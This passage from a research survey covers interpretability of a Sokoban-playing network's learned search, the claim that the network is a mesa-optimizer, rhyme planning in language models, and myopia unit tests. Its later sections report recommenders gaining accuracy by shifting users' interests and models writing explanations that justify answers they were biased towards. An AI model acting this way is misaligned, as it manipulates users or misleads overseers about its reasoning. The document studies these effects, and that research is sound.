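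The probes did far better than probes trained on the picture of the board. Also giving them the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network stores the information about a square at that square. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes appeared early in a level and grew from both ends, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels the first route looked promising but could not work, and a longer one replaced it a few steps later.

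Bush and colleagues take these replacements as signs that the network evaluates its plans. The pictures are consistent with that, but they don't show what standard the first route failed to meet or whether the network compared the two routes.

The evidence that the agent acts on these plans is much stronger. The researchers built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one, and tried to rewrite the plan. For a square with activations *g*, they computed

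*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ

where *w*ₖ is the list of 32 weights that the probe uses to recognise the value *k*. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In one set of levels the two routes were for the agent's own walk, and in the other they were for a box. For comparison, the researchers repeated everything with random weights of a similar size.

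| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights redirected the agent's walk more than a quarter of the time, though the rate varied widely between sets of random weights. Some of the 98.8% may therefore come from disrupting the short route rather than creating a new plan. This problem does not affect the box result in the third layer. Bush and colleagues made the 200 levels in each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so each set has fewer than 200 independent cases.

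They also followed the network through its first 50 million training steps. The better the probes could read a plan at a given point in training, the more extra levels the network solved when given five additional steps before moving. This links the stored routes to the behaviour that Guez and colleagues had called planning.

### Fifty steps ahead, and pacing

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC for two billion steps. The network received 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for completing the level, and lost 1 point for removing a box from a target and 0.1 for every step. A four-box level solved in 40 steps without removing any box from a target was therefore worth 4 + 10 − 4 = 10 points before discounting.

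They used similar probes, this time on hard levels from a standard collection. The probe for box directions correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. To test whether the network uses this information, they looked for the smallest change to the activations *h* that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / |*p*|²) · max(0, α − *h*·*p*)

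Here *p* is the list of the probe's weights and *h*·*p* is the probe's current score. If the score is 10 and α is 30, the formula raises it by 20, to 30. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes.

Changing the planned direction of a box made the agent act accordingly in 49.3% of cases. Some changes failed because the new direction would have made the level unsolvable, for example by leaving a box against a wall that it later had to move away from. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked without such an obvious dead end, which was 82.5% of cases. Changes made with the probe for the agent's own movements worked far less often, at 7.1% by the first measure and 20.7% by the second.

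This result seems to conflict with the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues reported, possibly because the experiments differed in difficulty and method. Bush and colleagues changed many squares along a route in simple levels and repeated most of the changes at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues used hard levels and changed only the square where the agent or box currently stood. They think some of the failures may have occurred because the activations on other squares still held the old route. The agent also often returned to a better route as soon as they stopped intervening.

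The agent sometimes walked in a loop and returned to its starting square without touching a box, losing 0.1 points for each step. The researchers recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium-difficulty levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. To find out whether the loops serve a purpose, they measured how well the probe's predicted moves matched the actual ones, using the F1 score, which is high only if most predicted moves are correct and few actual moves are missing. The score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at similar moments outside loops, so the agent looped when its plan was poor. The plan also improved faster during loops, with F1 rising by 0.96 percentage points per step instead of 0.60.

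Two further experiments support the idea that pacing gives the network more time to compute. In the first, the researchers showed the network the opening position for six extra steps without carrying out its moves. About three quarters of the early loops disappeared, and the network's success rate rose by 4.7%. In the second, they trained new networks that could also stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty, the more often these networks stood still, while the total number of steps spent waiting or looping stayed roughly constant. Training had apparently favoured delay before a push that might be irreversible. The network need not represent that it is delaying, and a probe trained to detect loops did only slightly better than always predicting a loop.

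None of this shows how the network compares plans. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They looked for the values of separate plans by training probes to predict the critic's output. A probe that used the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation, but probes for single squares did worse and showed no pattern matching the merits of different routes. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

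### How a route grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) changed their minds after examining the network's weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, they labelled its 96 channels one at a time. They found 59 path channels, of which 20 represent future box movements, 10 represent future agent movements and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight pick out the next move from the plan, eight mostly mark the positions of targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

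A path channel for "box down" is active on the squares from which a box will move down. If the plan is to push a box down twice and then right, the "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and the "right" channel on the third. Each push takes its direction from whichever channel is strongly active on the box's current square, and the network has no separate list of moves.

This scheme has a problem when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles it with separate short-term and long-term channels, which cover roughly the next 10 steps and the 40 after that. If the first box will go right and the second down, the short-term channel for "right" is active on the shared square and a long-term channel stores "down". Once the first box has passed, the "down" activation moves into the short-term channel.

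The network builds a route from small pieces of path that start at the boxes, the targets and the agent, and kernels extend these pieces. If "down" is active on a square, one kernel extends the path forward by activating "down" on the square below, where the box would arrive. Another extends it backward by activating "down" on the square above, because a box pushed down from there would arrive on the original square. These kernels extend the path in a straight line. Others, with smaller weights, add turns, so the route normally continues straight while it can. The pieces stop growing at a target or an obstacle.

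These kernels are part of a transition model, since they encode where a push takes a box. The abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, as published in the 2026 proceedings of a machine learning conference, also describes them as "part of" a learned transition model. The model is incomplete, because the network handles each box separately and nobody has found in it a representation of the whole board after a move. This kind of transition model is equally compatible with causal and evidential evaluation, as a later section explains.

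Walls and other obstacles put negative activation into the path channels. The extension kernels spread negative values along a route as they do positive ones, so a route that runs into a wall is erased from the blocked end back towards its start. Classical search programs do something similar when they prune, or abandon, a branch that cannot succeed.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20 × 20 level. Working backward from the target, the network reached a fork where the route could continue straight up or turn. The kernels for straight lines are stronger, so the route went up, turned at a wall and then ran into a second wall. Negative activation spread back from the second wall and weakened the upward branch at the fork. The other branch then grew until it met the route coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations near the second wall to be positive, the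 network kept the bad branch and planned a route through the wall.

They repeated the test on moments from 512 levels when a planned square had lost more than half its activation right after a neighbouring square's activation turned negative. Forcing the neighbour's activation to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative activation in short-term channels also comes from competition between directions, so the lower figure is not necessarily evidence against pruning.

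### Two equally good routes

That competition is easiest to see when a box can reach its target by two equally long routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appear within the first step. On the box's square, the "down" and "right" channels have almost the same activation, and for a while the network extends both routes from both ends. During the second step, the "down" activation on that square becomes higher than the "right" activation. The extension kernels then spread this difference along the rest of the route, and the route that begins by going right fades.

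The weights that connect different directions on the same square cause this. Each short-term channel reinforces itself and suppresses the others, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. Some invented numbers show how it turns a small lead into a decision. Suppose that at every update a channel keeps 1.5 times its own activation and loses an amount equal to its rival's. If "down" starts at 1.00 and "right" at 0.96, the sequence is:

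| Update | Down | Right | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.44 | −0.19 | 0.63 |

The lead grows two and a half times at each update, until one direction's activation turns negative and that direction drops out. The actual network also passes these sums through functions that keep activations within a fixed range, but the principle is the same. Something else has to break an exact tie. In the trained network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, regardless of the level. If "down" kept 1.6 times its own activation in the example, and both channels started at 1.00, "down" would move to 0.60 and "right" to 0.50, so "down" would win.

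When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, so the network needs these connections to choose between them. Long-term channels do not compete in this way, so a plan for later can persist while the network selects the next push.

The chess studies could not establish that Leela compares alternative lines of play. In the Sokoban network, researchers identified the weights through which one option suppresses another, and when they removed those weights, both options remained. They can also explain how the network extends a route on any board, whereas the chess experiments traced how information flowed in selected positions.

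Four other networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same clear pattern of suppression between directions. The arrangement therefore doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. In the main network, the pattern appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps.

### Features that predict and features that matter

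To check that the path channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the channels' contents at each step with what the network would have computed from the previous picture of the board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could still contribute an immediate response to the board, but they could not build up a plan over several steps.

Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Doing it to random sets of 37 path channels reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference is not only due to the number of channels. Most of the long-term planning therefore depends on path channels. The researchers think the other channels contribute a collection of rules of thumb that matter more on difficult levels.

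They next used 10,000 moments from play to test whether changing a channel according to its label would redirect the agent. They counted an attempt as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they aimed for. They compared the results with the best-case scores of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers changed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread across the board | 99.7% |
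| Next-move channels, on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

The next-move channels are close to the network's output, so their high scores are unsurprising. The probe rows are more informative. According to *Interpreting learned search*, the probes gave weight to both the path channels and channels that merely correlate with the plan. When researchers push the activations along a probe's learned direction, they therefore also change channels that do not affect the choice.

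The difference is small for boxes, where the margins of error overlap (86.3 ± 2.1 against 82.5 ± 2.5), but large for the agent's movements. The agent probe predicted those movements with an F1 score of 72%, yet using it to change the plan usually failed. Even the agent path channels reached only 53.2%, because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box and the researchers did not restrict the test to those moments.

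The same problem would affect a probe for an option's value. The Sokoban network has two candidates for such a value. One plays no part in the network's choice, but it appears to forecast reward more accurately than the other.

### A score or a race?

The activation in the path channels is one candidate for how the network evaluates its options. Taufeeque and colleagues compare it to a Q function, which gives the expected total future reward from taking an action in a given state. They have two main reasons. First, targets produce positive activation and obstacles produce negative activation, and both spread along a route as information about a future reward or failure should. Second, the network uses these activations to choose between routes, generally keeping the one with stronger activation.

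Taufeeque and colleagues find no difference in the activations between long and short routes that reflects the penalty of 0.1 points per step, as there would have to be if the activations measured future reward. With this penalty, a route with 13 pushes would score at least 0.6 points less than a route with 7, before discounting, if the two were otherwise alike. They suggest that the network prefers shorter routes because of how it builds them. Its kernels extend a route by one square per operation, so a short route normally connects the box to its target first, and the winner-takes-all mechanism then suppresses the others.

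To test this, they used a level with a route of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 on the right. They wrote unfinished versions of both into the network's memory, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, the network chose the shorter. Its choice depended on how soon a route would be complete, and total length made no difference.

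A race between paths can be a way of evaluating them. Breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths, extends every unfinished path by one step before it extends any path by two, and it stops when one reaches the goal. It does not need to compare the lengths of finished paths, because this order guarantees that the first to arrive is the shortest. If it were given a long path that was already nearly complete, it would make the same mistake as the Sokoban network. The experiment shows that the network does not store a route's length as part of its score, but not that it ignores outcomes, because only a route that reaches a target can win the race.

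The strength of a route's activation matters as well as its arrival time. In the first version of the test, both routes reached the target, and the longer one won because the kernels for straight lines had strengthened its activation. Straightness has some connection with reward in Sokoban. Each time a box changes direction by a right angle, the agent has to walk around it to push from another side, which takes at least two steps. A preference for straight routes could therefore stand in for part of the penalty for each step. Other influences are harder to justify, since moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the chosen route without making it better.

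On boards much larger than those used in training, activation fades as a route grows, and the network eventually fails to complete the route. The researchers' explanation is that training made the kernels only as strong as small boards required. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 lets the network solve some larger levels, although multiplying them by much more makes the plans unstable. The fading could also be a hint of something like discounting, since a value that counted distant rewards for less would fade too, but the researchers' explanation is simpler.

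The other candidate for a value is the critic, which is trained to predict future reward, including the step cost. Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably counts the active squares in the path channels, since the number of squares in the plan nearly determines how many steps remain. They had found in 2024 that activations averaged over the board explain at least 95% of the variation in the critic's output. The critic thus reads a plan that the network has built, and the network doesn't use the critic's output to choose a move. A researcher looking for expected reward would find the critic easily but learn little about how the network chose its route.

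The path activations work partly like a value function. They indicate whether a route still looks workable and determine which route the network keeps. The experiments do not show that they measure how much reward a route would bring. To test this, researchers could train the same network with targets of different worth and place the less valuable one closer to a box. If the activations on the box's square favoured the distant target, and did so more strongly as its reward increased, that would be much better evidence that they represent value than a preference for short routes is.

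### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimizers in theory, as networks with a search and an objective of their own. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found a real example. *Interpreting learned search* states that the Sokoban network settles whether there are agentic mesa-optimizers, meaning ones that pursue a goal by acting. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 conference talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but describe what they found as "sort of a value function".

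Part of the claim is well supported, because the network does three things that a collection of stored responses would not. It represents alternative routes at the same time, which the researchers had been unable to show in 2024. It chooses between them through an identifiable mechanism, and it can abandon a route after finding it blocked.

The case for an internal objective is weaker. The network marks the positions of targets, and its routes grow from them, so one can describe it as looking for a workable connection between a box and a target. But this description combines the target markers, the negative activation at walls and the order in which routes grow. The researchers have not isolated an objective that they could change while leaving the rest of the search intact. Whether the network has an internal objective depends on whether an objective built into the workings of a search counts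 as represented. If it doesn't, breadth-first search for the shortest path lacks one too, since its preference for short paths isn't written down anywhere in the algorithm.

The known mechanism also covers only part of the task. It chooses a box's direction one square at a time, and the rest of the route adjusts to the result. A full solution must also assign boxes to targets and put the pushes in a workable order. The agent sometimes carries out part of one box's plan, moves another box, and then returns to the first to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain when or how it switches between boxes. The agent may compare complete solutions in some way they have missed, or it may rely on the rules of thumb in channels they could not label.

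The experiments show that a learned standard can differ from the training reward without any sign in ordinary play. Training penalised every step, which favours short routes, but the network learned to favour whichever route connects first. The shorter route usually connects first because routes normally start growing at the same time. The researchers distinguished the two standards only by writing half-finished routes into the network's memory, which required knowing where the network stored its plans.

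## Language models that choose a rhyme before writing the line

The Sokoban researchers knew where to look for a plan because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. A language model has no board to guide the search. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training only rewards it for predicting the next one. Rhyming couplets are a convenient test of whether it still prepares for later words. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that the second line has to make sense and also rhyme with the first. A model that considers only the next word may reach the end of the line with no rhyme that fits. If it has already chosen a rhyme, it can pick earlier words that lead up to it. Experimenters also know in advance which word to watch, and they can check most rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary.

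In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They broke its activations down into features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on the line-break token, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had at first guessed that Claude wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model often wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they switched on features for "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with that word 70% of the time.

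The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan, or their tool missed some features. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note that the evidence comes from a few examples in a model whose weights are not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments. Maar's team and two others have looked for the same kind of planning in models that anyone can download.

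### The plan behind "an accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define latent planning, meaning planning that a model does not write out. Suppose the model has read *n* tokens. Something it represents internally counts as a plan for a later token or concept *t* if it meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output *t* at position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1.
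- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to output words before *t* that prepare for *t*.

When a model reads "Texas" in the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin, and ablating that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would meet the first condition but not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the city. The definition also excludes cases where later tokens are merely predictable. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far in advance, but the model would not need a plan.

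The simplest test uses the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", which is correct only because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen wrote or generated 458 such descriptions, 105 of which need "an", and gave them to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

To see inside these models they used transcoders, which are small networks that imitate one feed-forward step of the language model in a more readable form. If *h* is the list of activations entering the step, a transcoder computes

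*z* = *f*(A*h* + *b*)

output ≈ C*z* + *d*

where training sets the matrices A and C and the constants *b* and *d*, and *f* is a simple function such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The list *z* has 163,840 entries per layer, and training keeps most of them at zero for any one input. Each entry is a feature. The researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most, and they can calculate how much it directly raises or lowers later features.

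In the 14B model, features for "accountant" are active on the word "is", before the article. They activate features that promote saying "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features' activations. Where a model had chosen the right article, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had chosen the wrong one, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on descriptions that need "a", probably because "a" is the default.

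The "accountant" features influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features, rather than directly. The researchers tested this by changing the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker.

The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models correctly wrote "an" for some of the descriptions that required it, and the 14B model did so for more than 80%. When the middle-sized models failed, far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. In a similar task about dogs leaving a group, small models computed the correct number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so their failures do not come from a lack of knowledge. Models of every size did poorly on a Spanish version with "el" and "la", and the researchers found few planning features there.

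### Does the line prepare for the rhyme?

An article comes immediately or shortly before its noun, while a rhyme may be eight or ten tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen had the same models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but its features suggest that it does so with little planning. It starts the second line largely without using the rhyme. A few words before the end, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active, and attention heads then fetch the rhyming sound from the end of the first line.

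To test for a plan, the researchers suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a sound from another couplet. The larger models then ended the second line with the new sound up to about 40% of the time, which meets the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers took the original second line and the one written after this change, removed the last words of each, and let the model complete them while still pushing it towards the new rhyme. If the changed line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily when completing it. The model did about equally well with both lines, though the larger models did slightly better with the changed one.

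The researchers did find some preparation over short distances. In a minority of couplets, features for a specific word such as "night" became active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night". But when they boosted such features in the middle of simple stories, at most 10% of the 14B model's continuations contained the word, made sense and led up to it properly.

Maar and colleagues report more planning than this. They studied 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using rhyme families such as "-ight" and "-ing". For each pair of families they computed a steering vector,

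*s* = 1.5 × (average activations for the new rhyme − average activations for the old rhyme)

and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. One line that Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had written as "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure preparation, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, only the remaining words can suggest a rhyme. All the models returned to the intended rhyme family more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new family about as often as ordinary lines led to the old one.

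The results probably differ because the tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the rhyming sound was available to the model however the second line began, which could hide a small amount of preparation. The test by Maar and colleagues detects small amounts, but it counts preparation fully even when it starts very late. For example, "light" is easy to guess after "bathed in a golden", even if the first half of the line could have led to many other endings. Both sets of results are consistent with models that prepare for a rhyme over a few words and seldom over a whole line.

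### Where the rhyme is stored

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models, but this is weak evidence of a plan. If that word is "fright", its activations contain the sound of "fright", and even a model that chooses the rhyme only at the end of the second line will use that sound. Changing the sound is then much like changing the prompt. The line break has no sound, so an effect there suggests that the model has moved information about the rhyme forward before starting the second line. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

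Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes can decode at the line break with what the model uses. They tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe on the first word of the new line. For Gemma-3, the difference in accuracy grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. On ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

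They then used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". Across five such pairs, replacing the activations in all layers at once gave these results for four of the larger models:

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
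|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

None of the other ten models exceeded 7% at the line break. So the rhyme that can be read from Qwen3 32B and Llama-3.1 70B at that point has almost no effect on what they write.

In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui found that information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. When they replaced activations one layer at a time, the last word affected the rhyme in the early layers and lost most of its effect around layer 30, while the line break's effect grew, and replacing its activations at layer 33 changed the rhyme in 63% of cases. Replacing the output of single attention heads had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word and changed several together. They first ran the "fright" prompt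 with only the last word's activations replaced and recorded the heads' outputs at the line break. Then they ran the normal prompt and inserted those outputs. Inserting the outputs of five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the 63% they got by replacing the full activations at layer 33. Using randomly chosen heads instead had no effect. The 90% is a rough figure because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, and its margin of error extends past 100%.

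Even in Gemma 3 27B, the information needed to rhyme is available from both the last word of the first line and the line break after it. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from getting information from one or both of these positions. The model still rhymed well when they blocked either one, and failed only when they blocked both.

All three studies find that planning, as each measures it, becomes stronger with model size, but they disagree about where it starts. Maar and colleagues call it universal from 1B parameters upward, but they count steering on the last word as evidence of a plan. Hanna and Ameisen see only the beginnings of it at 4B to 8B, and Ma and Rui find a separate store for the rhyme in one of 14 models. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, so their result does not conflict with the finding on that model.

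A probe can mislead researchers about planned content as well as planned sounds. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal. In some models, a probe on the last token of the request predicted the animal fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3 8B. The researchers then replaced that token's activations in every layer with those from a request that had led to a different animal. The model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time and usually kept its original choice. The information the probe read evidently did not determine the animal, though the choice may depend on information spread over earlier tokens, which the experiment did not change.

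### One chosen word, or several with scores?

In most of the open models, the experiments changed the planned rhyme sound, which restricts the options but does not determine the word. Maar and colleagues also tried to steer two models towards either "light" or "night", which rhyme. They could change the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, much less than when they steered towards a whole rhyme family.

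The best candidates for rival options are "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both were active before the line began, and suppressing one led the model to end the line with the other. The model therefore had an alternative available, but it may not have compared the two, because the rhyming sound could have activated each word independently, with the stronger one shaping the line. In a network that plays Sokoban, researchers found the weights through which one route suppresses another. None of the rhyme studies reports anything similar, or a feature whose strength tracks how good a line ending in a given word would be.

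The model gives each possible next token a probability, but that describes only how likely the token is to come next. A shift from one word to another doesn't prove that the model compared them, just as a shift between moves doesn't prove that Leela did. A better test would vary the first line so that "rabbit" rhymes equally well but makes less and less sense. It would be evidence of a comparison if the "rabbit" features weakened at the line break as the sense got worse, and "habit" grew stronger only when the experimenters left the "rabbit" features free to change.

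### Why the step from board games is hard

Researchers can look for a plan at the line break in a couplet, as they can at the squares in chess and Sokoban, although only some models hold a usable plan there. Most decisions in language have no such place to look. A model can express the decision to accept an offer in countless ways, the wording may extend over many tokens, and an option that the model rejects may never appear in the text.

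Results on one task may not carry over to another. The attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions, and Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with common tasks. They suggest starting from broader actions, such as refusing a request, and tracing back what caused them, which would first require finding a direction in the activations that represents the action. They also suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct next token even after the model guesses wrong. The pre-caching experiments in the next section test whether training nonetheless rewards preparation for later tokens.

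Language models can also deliberate in writing. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit when the plan is part of the output, and implicit when it exists only in the activations. The rhyme studies concern implicit planning, and Hanna and Ameisen told Qwen-3 not to write out its reasoning before completing a couplet. A model that does write out its reasoning can list two options, give arguments for each and then use that text as input. The whole comparison doesn't have to happen in a single pass through the network, so a search of the activations at one token could miss most of it.

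Reading the text is easier, but the text may not show how the model reached its choice. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. In those cases, the answer shaped the reasoning. The same could happen when a model explains its choice in Newcomb's problem, so causal or evidential arguments in its explanation are not enough to identify the rule behind the choice.

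## Tests for whether a learned system is myopic

Researchers use "myopic" to describe training objectives, computation and evaluation. A training objective is myopic if it scores each output only by what follows immediately, as reinforcement learning does when the discount rate γ is 0. A network's computation is myopic if everything it computes at one step serves the output at that step. Its evaluation is myopic if it ranks its options by their immediate payoffs alone, as in the formula given earlier. A language model that settles on "rabbit" before it starts a line is computing more than the next word, so its computation isn't myopic, but this doesn't show that it puts any value on what comes after the next word.

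A myopic objective guarantees neither myopic computation nor myopic evaluation.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

A news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at predicting what its users will click, or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Changing users improves accuracy only later, so a myopic recommender should have no incentive to do it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether this holds for learning algorithms that engineers would expect to produce myopic behaviour. Its "unit tests" are tiny environments, each built to check this one property.

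In the main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma over and over, and its opponent in each round is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last round, defecting now raises this round's reward by ½ and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that values the next reward at γ times its size does better by cooperating if γ is above ½. An agent with γ = 0 should always defect, and it passes the test if it does. The agent can't see its previous move, and its policy is one number that sets its probability of defecting. The task is so easy that an agent will probably find any strategy that its training rewards.

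Krueger and colleagues first trained agents with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. With γ = 0, the agents passed almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At fixed intervals, it overwrites the worst-scoring fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. The rewards were unchanged and each learner still had γ = 0, but in large populations with short intervals the agents often learned to cooperate.

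One explanation is that selection takes into account a longer period than the learners optimise over. If selection happens every ten steps, a learner's score at the end of the interval depends partly on what it did earlier in the interval. To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over the interval. These learners also cooperated, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

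Population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step, so the length of the interval can't be the only cause. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns ½, and the algorithm replaces another learner with a copy of it. In the next round, the copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had cooperated, while the original defector earns −½. In the round after that, both defectors earn −½ and the three cooperators earn 0, so the algorithm starts to replace defectors with copies of cooperators.

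The selection step exploits a correlation between successive moves. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so cooperators tend to have higher rewards. The researchers found that the same correlation could lead to cooperation without any selection, in agents trained by Q-learning with γ = 0. Such an agent keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action, and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½. But the previous move is usually the same as the present one, so the average for defecting comes mostly from rounds with a reward of −½, and the average for cooperating mostly from rounds with a reward of 0.

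In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent went on cooperating most of the time, with its averages for cooperating and defecting both near −0.07. The payoffs suggest why this can last. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional defection earns ½ and raises the average for defecting. Once that average is higher, the agent switches to defecting, but it earns −½ from the second defection onward and soon switches back. This failure appeared only when the researchers started the agent with an invented memory of a bad round of defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate"; otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

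This second mechanism makes the test harder to interpret than its name suggests. Suppose an agent believes that its previous move matched its present one with probability *p*, and counts only the present reward. Its evidential scores are

cooperate: *p* · 0 + (1 − *p*) · (−1) = *p* − 1

defect: *p* · (−½) + (1 − *p*) · ½ = ½ − *p*

and cooperating wins if *p* is above ¾. A causal evaluator that counts only the present reward defects whatever it believes about its previous move. An agent that cooperates might therefore be far-sighted, or it might be myopic and evidential. The game is thus a small Newcomb-like problem, with the previous move in the place of the prediction.

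Krueger and colleagues also propose a remedy, context swapping, in which each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step. Another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation, and the first learner's current reward no longer depends on its own last move. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level, though populations of ten with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping removes both the later benefit and the correlation between an agent's last move and its current reward, so it can't show which of them caused the agent to cooperate. The method also failed in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made the recommender accurate sooner and shifted its users' interests further.

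A follow-up post, *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test*, applies the same game to language models. It calls systems "consequence-blind" if they do not act on incentives to influence their environment. The results are harder to interpret for language models, which may cooperate simply because people in their training text would. One commenter suggested testing models on text very unlike their training data, such as an invented language. Murphy and co-authors, who ran another early behavioural experiment, expected language models to be less myopic after fine-tuning on human feedback, because that training scores whole answers instead of single tokens.

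### Preparing for later tokens

Even basic language model training is less myopic than it looks. The loss that training reduces is a sum of errors, one for each token the model predicts. But when a transformer predicts token 20, its attention heads use activations that it computed at token 5. Training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change to it would alter the loss, so an error at token 20 also affects how the model learns to process token 5. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines how much difference this makes.

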